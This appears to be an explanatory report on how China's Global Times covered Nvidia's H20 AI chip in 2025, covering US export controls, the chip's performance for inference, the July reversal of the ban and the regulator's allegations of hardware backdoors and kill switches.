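# The Global Times on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025

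## The newspaper, the chip and the April 2025 export ban

In the summer of 2025 the Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, ran several articles about the H20, an artificial intelligence (AI) chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The US government had halted sales of the chip in April and allowed them again in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, which are hidden ways past a device's security controls. Foreign journalists often quote the tabloid as a proxy for the views of the Chinese government, whose opinion of the H20 would strongly influence whether Chinese companies bought it.

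### The Global Times

The People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, founded the Global Times (*Huanqiu Shibao*) in 1993. Its nationalistic coverage of world affairs was part of a commercial strategy from early on, according to The China Story's *The Global Times (Huanqiu shibao 环球时报) in Retrospect*. The People's Daily still owns all of it, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Many Faces of the People’s Daily*. People's Daily Online, a listed company that the same group controls, runs the tabloid's Chinese website, huanqiu.com. The paper's daily circulation exceeds two million copies.

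The English edition launched in 2009, when the government was funding an effort to compete with foreign media. China Digital Times notes that it has its own office and a foreign staff, and has occasionally covered subjects sensitive to the censors, such as the rapid spread in 2014 of tools for getting around China's internet controls. It was also less nationalistic than the Chinese edition in its first years, though the two have since become more alike. The magazine Novasia warns that an English article still does not always match what Chinese readers get. The Nvidia editorials of February 2024 and April 2025 ran in both languages with nearly the same text.

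Scholars disagree about how much official weight the paper carries. Kingsley Edney, who studies Chinese propaganda, has described it as unrepresentative of the government's general position. Tongzhou Ran and Zhangbo Liu acknowledged that view in the journal *Media Asia* in 2024, but added that many observers still see the paper as a channel for the hawkish wing of the political elite. Hu Xijin, its editor until 2021, has said that it prints what officials think in private but do not say in public. In May 2016 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which summoned Nvidia nine years later, criticised the paper for "fabricating" news about subjects including the United States and the South China Sea. An article in the Global Times is therefore fair evidence of what the party tolerates in its press, but poor evidence of government decisions. Major policy changes appear first in the People's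 Daily, as Novasia points out.

The type of article also matters. An editorial (*sheping*) carries no author's name and gives the newspaper's own view. The Chinese edition puts *sheping* before the headline, and the English edition puts "Global Times editorial" after it. A signed commentary gives its author's view, which the editors can publish without endorsing. A news report relays events and other people's statements, although reporters can slant it through their choice of experts to quote. The English edition also has a column, "GT Voice", with the byline "By Global Times" instead of a person's name. One example, Global Times' *Stock Market's Reaction to Nvidia's Results a Reminder for Washington* (2025), from late August, resembles an editorial but lacks the label.

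Foreign reports easily confuse these types of article. When the Taipei Times (2023) reported the tabloid's first comments on Nvidia's new chips for China, it attributed them to "a commentary". The original, Global Times' *Washington and Nvidia should not be ‘Catch me if you can’* (2023), was an unsigned editorial.

### The H20

Two rounds of American export controls shaped the H20's design. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut off China's access to high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 to keep them from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia responded with two versions that complied with the rules, the A800 and H800. A year later Washington blocked those too by capping how much computing power a chip could have for its size. Within a month the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported on three replacements,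 including the H20.

Three numbers describe such a chip for most purposes: how many arithmetic operations it performs per second, how much memory it has, and how fast data moves between the memory and the processor (the memory bandwidth). *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a paper on running language models efficiently, gives datasheet figures for the H20 and for the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship. The table compares them with figures that Huawei's engineers and others have published for Huawei's Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative.

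| Chip | 8-bit floating-point operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | no dedicated 8-bit floating-point support | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power (296 divided by 1,979), but 20 per cent more memory capacity and 19 per cent more memory bandwidth. The H800 matches the H100 on all three of Liu's measures. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) supports the H100 figures. It lists the same memory capacity and bandwidth, and about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is half the 8-bit rate.

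The effect of the missing 85 per cent of computing power depends on what the buyer uses the chip for. In training, a computer builds a model by running huge amounts of text through it in batches and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Training processes many pieces of text at once, so the chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations, and the speed of those calculations limits the speed of training. A chip with a seventh of the computing power is therefore poorly suited to training.

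Inference has two phases. In the first, the model reads the user's whole prompt in parallel, and arithmetic is usually the limit here too. In the second, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls this phase "inherently memory bound" and reports that 64-bit computing power on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

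A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Take a model with 50 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and a single user. To write one token the chip must read 50 gigabytes. At 4.0 terabytes per second the H20 needs 12.5 milliseconds for that, so it can write at most 80 tokens a second; the H100's ceiling is 67. Reading a prompt takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^15 operations for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The H100 could get through it in half a second, while the H20 needs 3.4 seconds. (Both figures ignore overheads and the extra work that long texts bring.)

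Liu makes the same point for a real type of workload through a ratio, computing power divided by bandwidth. It tells how many operations a chip can perform for each byte that arrives from memory:

- H20: 296 ÷ 4.0 ≈ 74 operations per byte
- H100: 1,979 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 590 operations per byte

A large model like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, writing answers to 64 requests at once, needs only about 11 operations for each byte it reads from memory. An H20 that uses 80 per cent of its bandwidth on this work uses 12 per cent of its computing power. By the same formula, an H100 would use about 1.5 per cent, so nearly all the computing power that the export rules removed would have gone unused. These figures are calculated limits, but Liu also measured a working cluster of 16 H20s, which reached 81 per cent of the advertised bandwidth and 89 per cent of the advertised 8-bit computing power.

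The Global Times and others have called Nvidia's chips for China "downgraded", a word that thus fits the H20 on one measure out of three. American critics of the sales emphasized this, arguing that cheap inference was what China needed most to spread AI through its economy. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* sets out this argument at length.

Comparison with Huawei's chips is harder. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the Ascend 910C, which Huawei's engineers call the Ascend 910, as two processor dies in one package with eight stacks of memory. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on programming the chip, gives 64 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each die. The table doubles these figures, which gives the 910C more memory than the H20 and four-fifths of its bandwidth. The table omits the older 910B because its specifications are an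 unreliable guide to its performance. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated the 910B in two ways, drawing on servers in Shanghai that include both H20s and 910Bs. The rating they calibrated on experience differs by 31 per cent from the one they derived from the datasheet.

Chinese buyers were choosing software as well as hardware. Rhodium's analysts judged in July 2025 that CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, remained far easier to use than Huawei's equivalent. They also reported that estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make that year ranged from 200,000 to more than 700,000.

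### The licence requirement

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which under American export law tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a given product. The letter covered the H20 and chips of equivalent performance. On the same day Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent. Three months later, Rhodium Group noted that no general rule had made the restriction permanent. The new requirement also applied to the MI308, made by rival chipmaker AMD, according to China Daily's *Testing times for US as ill-judged tariff attack* (2025).

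The 2023 rules had limited computing power. The April 2025 requirement applied to chips with bandwidth similar to the H20's, according to City News Service's *Nvidia CEO in China as US tech curbs, trade war threaten sales* (2025), so it restricted the feature that made the H20 good at inference. Part of the pressure for the requirement came from DeepSeek's success at the start of the year. According to Rhodium, some in Washington concluded that controls had to cover inference chips as well if they were to limit how widely China could deploy models like DeepSeek's.

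The measure was legally a licence requirement, so the government could still approve sales, but in practice sales stopped, and TechNode (2025) described it as an "indefinite ban". Nvidia said it expected a $5.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy, and its shares fell about 7 per cent on 16 April. The charge did not include lost sales, which Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, put at $15 billion in an interview on 19 May. Fortune (2025) reported that he had earlier told CNBC that the Chinese market might be worth $50 billion within two or three years, and that missing it would be "a tremendous loss".

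### The editorial of 19 April 2025

Huang flew to Beijing within days of the announcement. On 17 April he met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the head of China's trade promotion council. He told the council head that Nvidia would serve the Chinese market "unswervingly". On 18 April he met the mayor of Shanghai. The English edition covered the trip in a straightforward news report, Global Times' *Nvidia CEO visits Shanghai, stressing commitment to China market after 30-year growth* (2025), which consisted mostly of courtesies from both sides.

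The editorial, published in Chinese as Global Times' *英伟达“坚定不移服务中国市场”背后是什么* (2025), came out just after midnight on 19 April. It attributed Nvidia's pledge to American business wanting no part of Washington's trade war. The English version, reposted as Dissident Voice's *What Lies behind Nvidia’s Commitment to “unswervingly serving the Chinese market”*, described Huang's visit as "indirect resistance" by American companies to their government's protectionism. Only the Chinese version qualified this claim with "to some extent". The editorial also quoted Huang with approval as saying that Nvidia and the Chinese market had grown together.

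The Global Times then moved on from the company. It cited a Pew Research Center poll in which fewer Americans saw China as an enemy, a TikTok trend for unpacking cheap Chinese goods, and a lawsuit against the tariffs that California's governor was planning, and it warned the US government that American voters might turn against it. The editorial mentioned the H20 once, in a clause about American measures against China. It did not discuss the chip's performance or safety, or whether Chinese firms would do better to buy from Huawei.

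That silence is weaker evidence of goodwill towards the chip than it may look. The editorial attacked tariffs, using Nvidia as its opening example, and a complaint that Washington was withholding the H20 would have conflicted with the claim that nobody in China needed it. There is better evidence of the friendly tone towards the company, which was already an old habit. In November 2023, the Global Times editorial on the first reports of the new chips had treated Nvidia as a legitimate business struggling to survive political interference. China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, also wrote warmly of Huang's visit two days after the Global Times did.

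An earlier editorial, Global Times' *Nvidia’s pragmatic approach to Chinese market is worth Washington’s reflection* (2024), from February of that year, was cooler about the products. It called Nvidia a victim of American policy and welcomed it to compete in China, but said its "downgraded" chips were getting a tepid response there, which it attributed to reluctant customers and the progress of Chinese substitutes. It added that no big market would simply wait for Nvidia to find a solution. The Chinese text, Global Times' *英伟达对待中国市场的务实值得华盛顿深思* (2024), makes the same points. The paper's editorials had therefore welcomed Nvidia while arguing that China could do without its cut-down chips well over a year before the H20 became a dispute between governments.

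The paper's website was still covering Huang sympathetically in May. In the news report *英伟达CEO:美国对华H20芯片禁令“令人深感痛苦”,限制措施是短视行为*, Suo (2025) relayed his description of the H20 ban as deeply painful and his view that it was short-sighted because it would speed up China's own chip development. Suo ended the report with a related complaint from China's commerce ministry that Washington was now interfering even with Chinese companies' use of Chinese-made chips inside China.

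## July 2025: commentary on the return of H20 sales

Jensen Huang met President Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025, then flew to Beijing for his third visit to China that year. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had assured it that licences "will be granted". AMD announced similar plans for its MI308. In Beijing the next day, Huang told Chinese journalists that Washington had already approved the exports. *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) also reported an approval. But by 16 July Huang was describing the licences as still in process and had no new orders, according to Caixin's *Nvidia Will Soon Be Allowed to Resume Sales of AI Chips* (2025). The Commerce Department began issuing licences only in August, the South China Morning Post reported. Chinese newspapers in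 July were therefore discussing promised licences. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July, Fortune reported a month later.

American officials gave several reasons for allowing H20 sales again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a bargaining chip that the United States had used in trade talks in Geneva and London. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that the sales were part of the deal under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. China's commerce ministry contradicted him on 18 July, saying that Washington had approved the sales on its own initiative. Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025) translates the ministry's statement. Rhodium Group pointed out that Bessent himself had told the Senate after the London talks that there would be no exchange of chips for rare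 earths.

Lutnick's other explanation became much better known. In a television interview on 15 July, he said that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips, and that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* quotes the remark and notes that "addicted" is a loaded word in China, where leaders reportedly found it insulting.

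### News reports and a translation

The Global Times first treated the announcement as ordinary business and diplomatic news. On 16 July, its Chinese edition ran a report by staff reporter Ni Hao. *黄仁勋在华宣布消息,预计不久后启动交付,英伟达获准向中国出口H20芯片* (Ni, 2025) gave both Huang's claim of approval and Nvidia's more cautious wording. It included Bessent's "bargaining chip" comment and the foreign ministry's standard protest against turning trade into a weapon. It also quoted a banker at Union Bancaire Privée, who had told Bloomberg that the decision was good for Nvidia, Chinese technology companies and US-China relations.

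Ni interviewed one Chinese expert, Xiang Ligang, head of an industry group called the Zhongguancun information consumption alliance. Xiang said that Nvidia could not afford to abandon a market with such potential. He thought Washington had gradually realised that its restrictions were not stopping Chinese technology, and that it also felt pressure from Chinese competitors and wanted to protect its own companies. He neither welcomed nor condemned the reversal when he spoke to Ni, but he told China Daily that it was "a win-win result" (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia to resume sale of H20 chips to China*). Nobody in Ni's report urged Chinese companies to refuse the chip or accused Washington of selling it to hurt Huawei. Lutnick gave his interview the day before the report was published, perhaps too late for Ni to use.

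The English edition's unsigned news item, Global Times' *H20 chips cleared for sales to Chinese market* (2025), was shorter and mostly relayed a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. It ended with Huang assuring American viewers that China's military would not depend on US technology, because access to it "could be limited at any time".

On 24 July the Chinese edition published Qiao Heng's translation of a Politico article by Aaron Mak. Politico had asked in its headline whether the technology giants had just beaten the China hawks; the Global Times replaced this with a plainer question about what was going on. Mak reported the objections of American politicians and former officials, then the argument for the sales, that Nvidia's products would make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security doubted this, telling Mak that China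 knew better than to rely on a rival for something so important and that its companies would build an alternative. The opinions are those of Mak and the people he interviewed, but the editors chose to present the American argument about dependence to Chinese readers.

No July editorial about the H20 has been found in either edition, and the only GT Voice column on Nvidia found from that summer is dated 28 August. Hu Xijin, the paper's former editor, commented in his own name. According to ThePrint's *China doesn’t trust Nvidia chips*, he attributed the chip's return to the growing strength of companies like Huawei and dismissed the idea that the U.S. was being generous.

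### Hao Min's commentary

The July article that comes closest to an attack on the H20 is a signed commentary in the Chinese edition, which the Global Times published on 21 July. Hao Min, dean of the law school at the University of International Relations in Beijing, set out to explain why the United States would ban a chip in April and release it in July. The argument has four steps:

1. Chinese companies had brought out chips with performance close to the H20's.
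2. If the ban continued, American companies would lose the Chinese market, and China might free itself from American technology sooner.
3. Washington therefore reopened sales to help American products win markets and set industry standards.
4. The same decision was meant to restrict and delay the marketing and use of Chinese chips.

Most of the commentary is about optical instruments. Hao, who had visited the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics three years earlier, argued that chips were following almost exactly the same course. In the early 1950s China could not make optical glass, and Western countries either charged enormous prices for key equipment or refused to sell it. The Changchun researchers produced their first batch of glass in 1953. By 1958 they had built eight kinds of precision instrument, including an electron microscope. China's first ruby laser followed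 in 1961, ten months after the American original by Hao's count. Western suppliers then had to cut their prices sharply. Hao also described Wang Jiaqi, an engineer who wore his best suit to a missile-sight trial aboard a submarine so that, if foreigners ever recovered his body, they would see from his clothes that he was Chinese.

Hao drew a general rule from this history. The commentary credits the rule to unnamed experts and calls it the "marginal control effect". Under this rule, the United States relaxes its controls once a Chinese product comes close in performance and its makers are quickly raising output and cutting costs. It does so to squeeze the Chinese product out of the market, keep China dependent and stop Chinese suppliers from expanding abroad.

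The optics story supports only part of Hao's rule. Foreign sellers lowered their prices after a Chinese competitor appeared, but Hao gave no case of a government lifting an export ban on optical equipment for that reason. The pattern also has a less hostile explanation. Officials who design export controls have long asked whether the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere, because if so, a ban costs the seller money and denies the buyer little. Rhodium's analysts call this the "foreign availability" argument and thought the Trump administration was returning to it. They expected Washington to release better chips as Huawei improved, while still blocking the machines Chinese factories needed to make chips. We would expect the same behaviour under Hao's rule, so observing it would not show which explanation is right.

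In a surprisingly mild conclusion, Hao's commentary calls the renewed sales "a good thing" that would let Chinese companies combine domestic and foreign resources and benefit both sides. Its only caveat is that China should keep developing its own technology.

Hao did not argue in the Global Times article that China should reject the H20, but other Chinese writers drew much stronger conclusions from similar premises. A columnist in Guangdong, quoted by Asia Times, compared the H20 to "poisoned wine", alluding to the idiom about a thirsty man who drinks poison. A widely discussed post on the social network Weibo demanded retaliatory tariffs, ThePrint reported.

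### The American motive

Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had both said almost what Hao accused Washington of thinking. An article on China Daily's online forum quotes Sacks as saying that the sales would "deprive Huawei of basically having this giant market share in China", and that handing Huawei the whole market would amount to subsidising its research. Hao's claim about direct pressure on Chinese chips also had a basis, because the Commerce Department had issued guidance in May that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American export controls. China's commerce ministry was still protesting against the guidance in its statement of 18 July.

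The forum article itself gives a reason for caution, since it describes Lutnick and Sacks as largely trying to offset political pressure at home. Both men were defending an unpopular sale to a rival country, and describing it as a blow to Huawei was an obvious way to do that. Bessent's mention of a bargaining chip and Lutnick's mention of a magnet deal point to a simpler trade concession, and Huang had been lobbying for months. Preserving Chinese dependence was an openly stated aim, but the public record does not establish that it was the deciding reason for allowing the sales. Nvidia again warned Congress in a late 2026 statement that export restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, according to Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial that dismissed this thinking as "zero-sum".

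### Near parity and Chinese demand

The first and last steps of Hao's argument are hard to reconcile. If Chinese chips had caught up, and buyers could get enough of them, the H20's return would have done little to slow their adoption. The H20 could hold back Huawei only if many customers still preferred it.

Hao had a reasonable case on the speed of a single chip. CCTV's report of 15 July, which the Global Times' website carried as *黄仁勋:将开始向中国市场销售H20芯片* (2025), rated the H20's overall performance slightly above that of Huawei's Ascend 910B. An older Reuters report, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*, had put the 910B about 10 per cent ahead. The AI newsletter article *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* rated the H20's processing power as roughly comparable with that of the 910B and the newer 910C, but its memory as larger and faster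 than that of any Huawei chip. The 910C's memory is in fact larger than the H20's, though slower.

Most people in the Chinese industry still considered the H20 the best choice for inference on performance and cost, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. Software was one reason. The Guangdong columnist who wrote of poisoned wine conceded that the 910B was better at many training tasks, but thought Nvidia's CUDA software made customers reluctant to leave. By his account, Alibaba preferred H20s for moving its existing AI systems, while the 910B was more likely to sell to state-owned companies.

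Supply was the other reason. Hao acknowledged that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were "still working to meet domestic demand". Rhodium's higher figure for Ascend output in 2025, 700,000 chips or more, also counts processor dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for Huawei through intermediaries, in breach of US controls, so it is a poor measure of what Chinese factories could produce on their own.

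Nvidia was preparing for large sales. At the end of July, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from TSMC. According to Deutsche Welle's account of the report, one source said that strong Chinese demand had persuaded the company to stop relying on existing stock. Analysts put that stock at 600,000 to 900,000 chips, according to a MarketWatch report that Luo Yunmei summarised for the Taiwanese site cnyes. Together, the order and the stock would total 900,000 to 1.2 million chips, more than Rhodium's higher figure for a year of Ascend production. These estimates are rough, however, and Geopolitechs found that most people in the Chinese industry expected only 300,000 to 400,000 H20s to reach the country, though some guessed as many as a million.

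An order to a manufacturer shows what Nvidia expected to sell, but there is less evidence from the buyers themselves. Reuters reported that ByteDance and Tencent were applying for H20s; ByteDance denied it and Tencent did not comment. A China Daily article of 13 August, republished by Asia News Network as *Demand for Nvidia’s H20 chip lacklustre in China* (2025), cited industry sources who described demand as tepid. By then, though, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over security, giving buyers a new reason to hesitate or keep quiet about their plans. The July reports better show what companies wanted before the government intervened, and they suggest that Chinese chips, though close to the H20 in the laboratory, could not yet replace it in the market.

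### The American case against the sales

Many American critics thought Lutnick had the effect of the sales backwards. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued in *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025) that the H20 would help China bring AI into its armed forces while the country kept working towards self-sufficiency. The institute said Chinese military units had avoided domestic chips because they performed worse, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's assurance that the military did not need Nvidia.

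John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July to ask him to keep the ban. He called the prospect of Chinese companies training AI on H20s a "strategic threat", according to S&P Global. The H20 performs worst at training, so the objection is stronger for inference, where the chip could help Chinese companies serve their models to customers around the world. Sobolik wrote in *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling* that those who expected the sales to make Beijing reliant on Washington were ignoring decades of experience.

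These objections are compatible with much of what Hao wrote, because the H20 was useful to Chinese companies that build and run AI models but was a strong competitor for Chinese companies that design chips. The economic historian Chris Miller had made a similar point about the American side in the Politico article, saying that chipmakers would profit but American AI companies might face stronger Chinese rivals. He later wrote in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas* that the reversal had "looked like a straightforward win for China".

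Rhodium's analysts doubted that the dependence would last. They expected Chinese companies to buy H20s for immediate needs and keep investing in Huawei's chips as insurance against another ban. If Washington allowed sales of better American chips whenever Huawei improved, China would have even more reason to support Huawei. Beijing could also overrule its companies' preferences. Energy-efficiency rules that its planning agency had introduced in 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, though officials could choose not to enforce them.

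## August 2025: the claim that the H20 could hide a backdoor

On 31 July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice, in which the CAC said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for exported advanced chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". It did not name the experts and published no technical evidence.

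Some English reports overstated the charge. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted a version in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking". A company can have a mature technology without building it into a particular product, and the CAC's notice left open whether Nvidia had done so.

A summons is a meeting at which a Chinese agency demands explanations, not a penalty. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, all of which let regulators call in a company when they find significant risks. According to Geopolitechs, a company that refuses to fix a known flaw faces a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Nvidia. The CAC had not opened a formal cybersecurity review of Nvidia, which would have been far worse. It opened one into the American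 memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products.

In *For Nvidia*, Chen (2025) reports that people close to the CAC told him the regulator worried that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia chips remotely, and that it wanted to warn American chip companies. Chen thought the summons was probably a political signal to a domestic audience, since Nvidia had already been selling H20s in China and the CAC had not stopped the sales.

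### The Chip Security Act

The CAC's notice referred to real lawmakers. In May 2025 Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat and trained physicist, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. The bill was meant to expose smuggling. As introduced, it would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification in exported advanced chips, according to Legis1.

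In the strictest form of location verification, a chip signals where it is when it comes online. A server in a known place can check this by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies with a 10-millisecond round trip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This method shows roughly where the chip is, but it doesn't let anyone switch the chip off.

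Foster wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting, according to the Global Times. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* also describes a lawmaker's proposal for "boot restrictions" alongside location checks. Such a restriction would be a kind of kill switch, so the CAC had some reason to connect American policy with remote shutdown. But the bill does not require one. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, quotes a clause under which the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The fund concludes that the act forbids kill switches, but under the quoted clause a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

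The bill also had American critics, some of whom shared the Chinese concern about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the features the bill would require to compromise systems that depend on the chips.

The bill had not moved since its introduction when the CAC summoned Nvidia, according to Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days. Rehman's *Basic Problems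 With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that it also lets the department choose between methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. A company could therefore comply without putting anything new in its chips.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed.

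### The article of 12 August

On 12 August 2025, the Chinese edition of the Global Times published a news report on how backdoors could be installed in chips, under a headline warning that there were plenty of tricks for doing so. Staff reporter Ma Jun and special correspondent Wu Yan wrote that US government departments had several ways to plant a backdoor, perhaps without the manufacturer's knowledge. They repeated the CAC's claim about mature technology and summarised the Chip Security Act as requiring tracking in all high-end AI chips within 180 days, without explaining that the period would begin only if the bill became law.

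Most of the technical material came from two Chinese security companies. One was 360, founded by Zhou Hongyi, and the other was Qi An Xin, whose threat intelligence centre supplied further examples. Both sell protection against threats like those they described, so they stood to gain if Chinese organisations became more worried about foreign hardware. They also know the subject, and what they described is technically plausible. The remaining named expert was an academic, Liu Xinran of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The article does not report that any of them had examined an H20.

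Zhou began by saying that some manufacturers had added a small second processor that monitors and controls the main one and has its own operating system and means of communication. Its official purpose is to help manage the computer, but a flaw in its software or a deliberate backdoor could let an outsider use it for secret operations while the main processor ran normally.

Zhou thought a backdoor would be easier to create through software than through hardware. An operating system controls a graphics processor (GPU) such as the H20 through a program called a driver. GPU drivers are large and complicated, which makes hostile code easier to hide. Manufacturers also update them, and customers can seldom examine every update thoroughly, so a driver that was safe at purchase could become unsafe later. Zhou said hidden code could work out a device's location from nearby Wi-Fi networks and record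 how long the device had been running. The Wi-Fi example suits a laptop better than an H20, which normally sits in a data centre and communicates by cable.

Qi An Xin's analysts described two ways to disable a chip. One is a circuit in the chip's power management section that, on a remote command, could cut the power, make the voltage unstable, or change the clock frequency so that the chip stopped working properly. The other is a modified start-up program that could check the chip's location or authorisation and refuse to start the chip if the check failed. The program could also let the chip start but run slowly or without some of its functions.

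In a closed data centre, a power circuit that waits for a command is useless if the command cannot reach it, and commenters on Schneier's post pointed out that many secure sites block outside connections. A start-up check could still work offline if the chip needed fresh permission at intervals and shut down when none arrived. But this would be hard to keep secret, because the chips would fail for every customer who kept them offline.

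The last route Zhou described was tampering without the manufacturer's knowledge. He said that people from an American intelligence agency had once broken into an American hard-disk company and put malicious code in the firmware (the built-in software) of new drives, which then collected users' secrets. The article does not name the agency or the company, or give a date, so readers cannot check the story. If such an operation is possible, Nvidia's denial could be sincere but wrong.

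### The Clipper chip and the Intel setting

The Global Times also named two American products as precedents. The first was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Under a system called key escrow, the government would keep access to the keys so that officials could decode calls. Researchers later found serious flaws in the chip.

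Ma and Wu took the Clipper example from Nvidia, which had raised it a week earlier in a statement denying the charge. Nvidia argued that Clipper proved backdoors make everyone less safe, and that Washington should never again ask for one. The Global Times quoted this criticism approvingly but used the case as evidence of how American intelligence agencies behave. Both readings are fair, and Clipper does show that the US government once wanted access built into a commercial chip. But Clipper was a public programme whose escrow system people could debate and reject, so it is more like the Chip Security Act than a secret function in the H20.

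The second precedent, involving Intel's Management Engine, is weaker. The engine is a small, separate controller that Intel has included with nearly all its processors since 2008. In 2017 researchers at a Russian security company found a hidden setting in its firmware. Qi An Xin's analysts called this a hardware backdoor and said the NSA had allegedly asked Intel for a "backdoor switch".

The article itself says, however, that changing the setting to 1 disables the Management Engine. It does not let anyone into the computer or shut down the main processor. The Management Engine is a second processor of the kind that Zhou had warned about, so turning it off would close one possible way in. If the NSA did ask for the setting, it may have wanted to protect its own computers from the Management Engine. The Global Times could have made a better case with the Management Engine itself, which is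 powerful and which most owners cannot inspect. The setting does show that a manufacturer can leave an undocumented control in a widely used product for years before outsiders find it.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia answered the CAC on the day of the summons, telling Chinese journalists that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August. Its author was David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

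Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He directed the "should not" at Washington, arguing that any hidden control would be a single point of failure that criminals and hostile governments could also use. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He rejected the comparison with features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because these are optional software under the user's control.

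The statement is a clear denial from someone in a position to know, but it is not independent evidence. Nvidia had billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake, and Reber offered no new test results or source code for outsiders to check. But lying would have been very risky for Nvidia, since it could have lost customers in every country if anyone had discovered a backdoor.

### Whether the H20 contained a backdoor

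Nobody seriously disputed that someone could build a backdoor into an AI chip. Reber assumed that kill switches were feasible when he argued against them. On tracking, Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".

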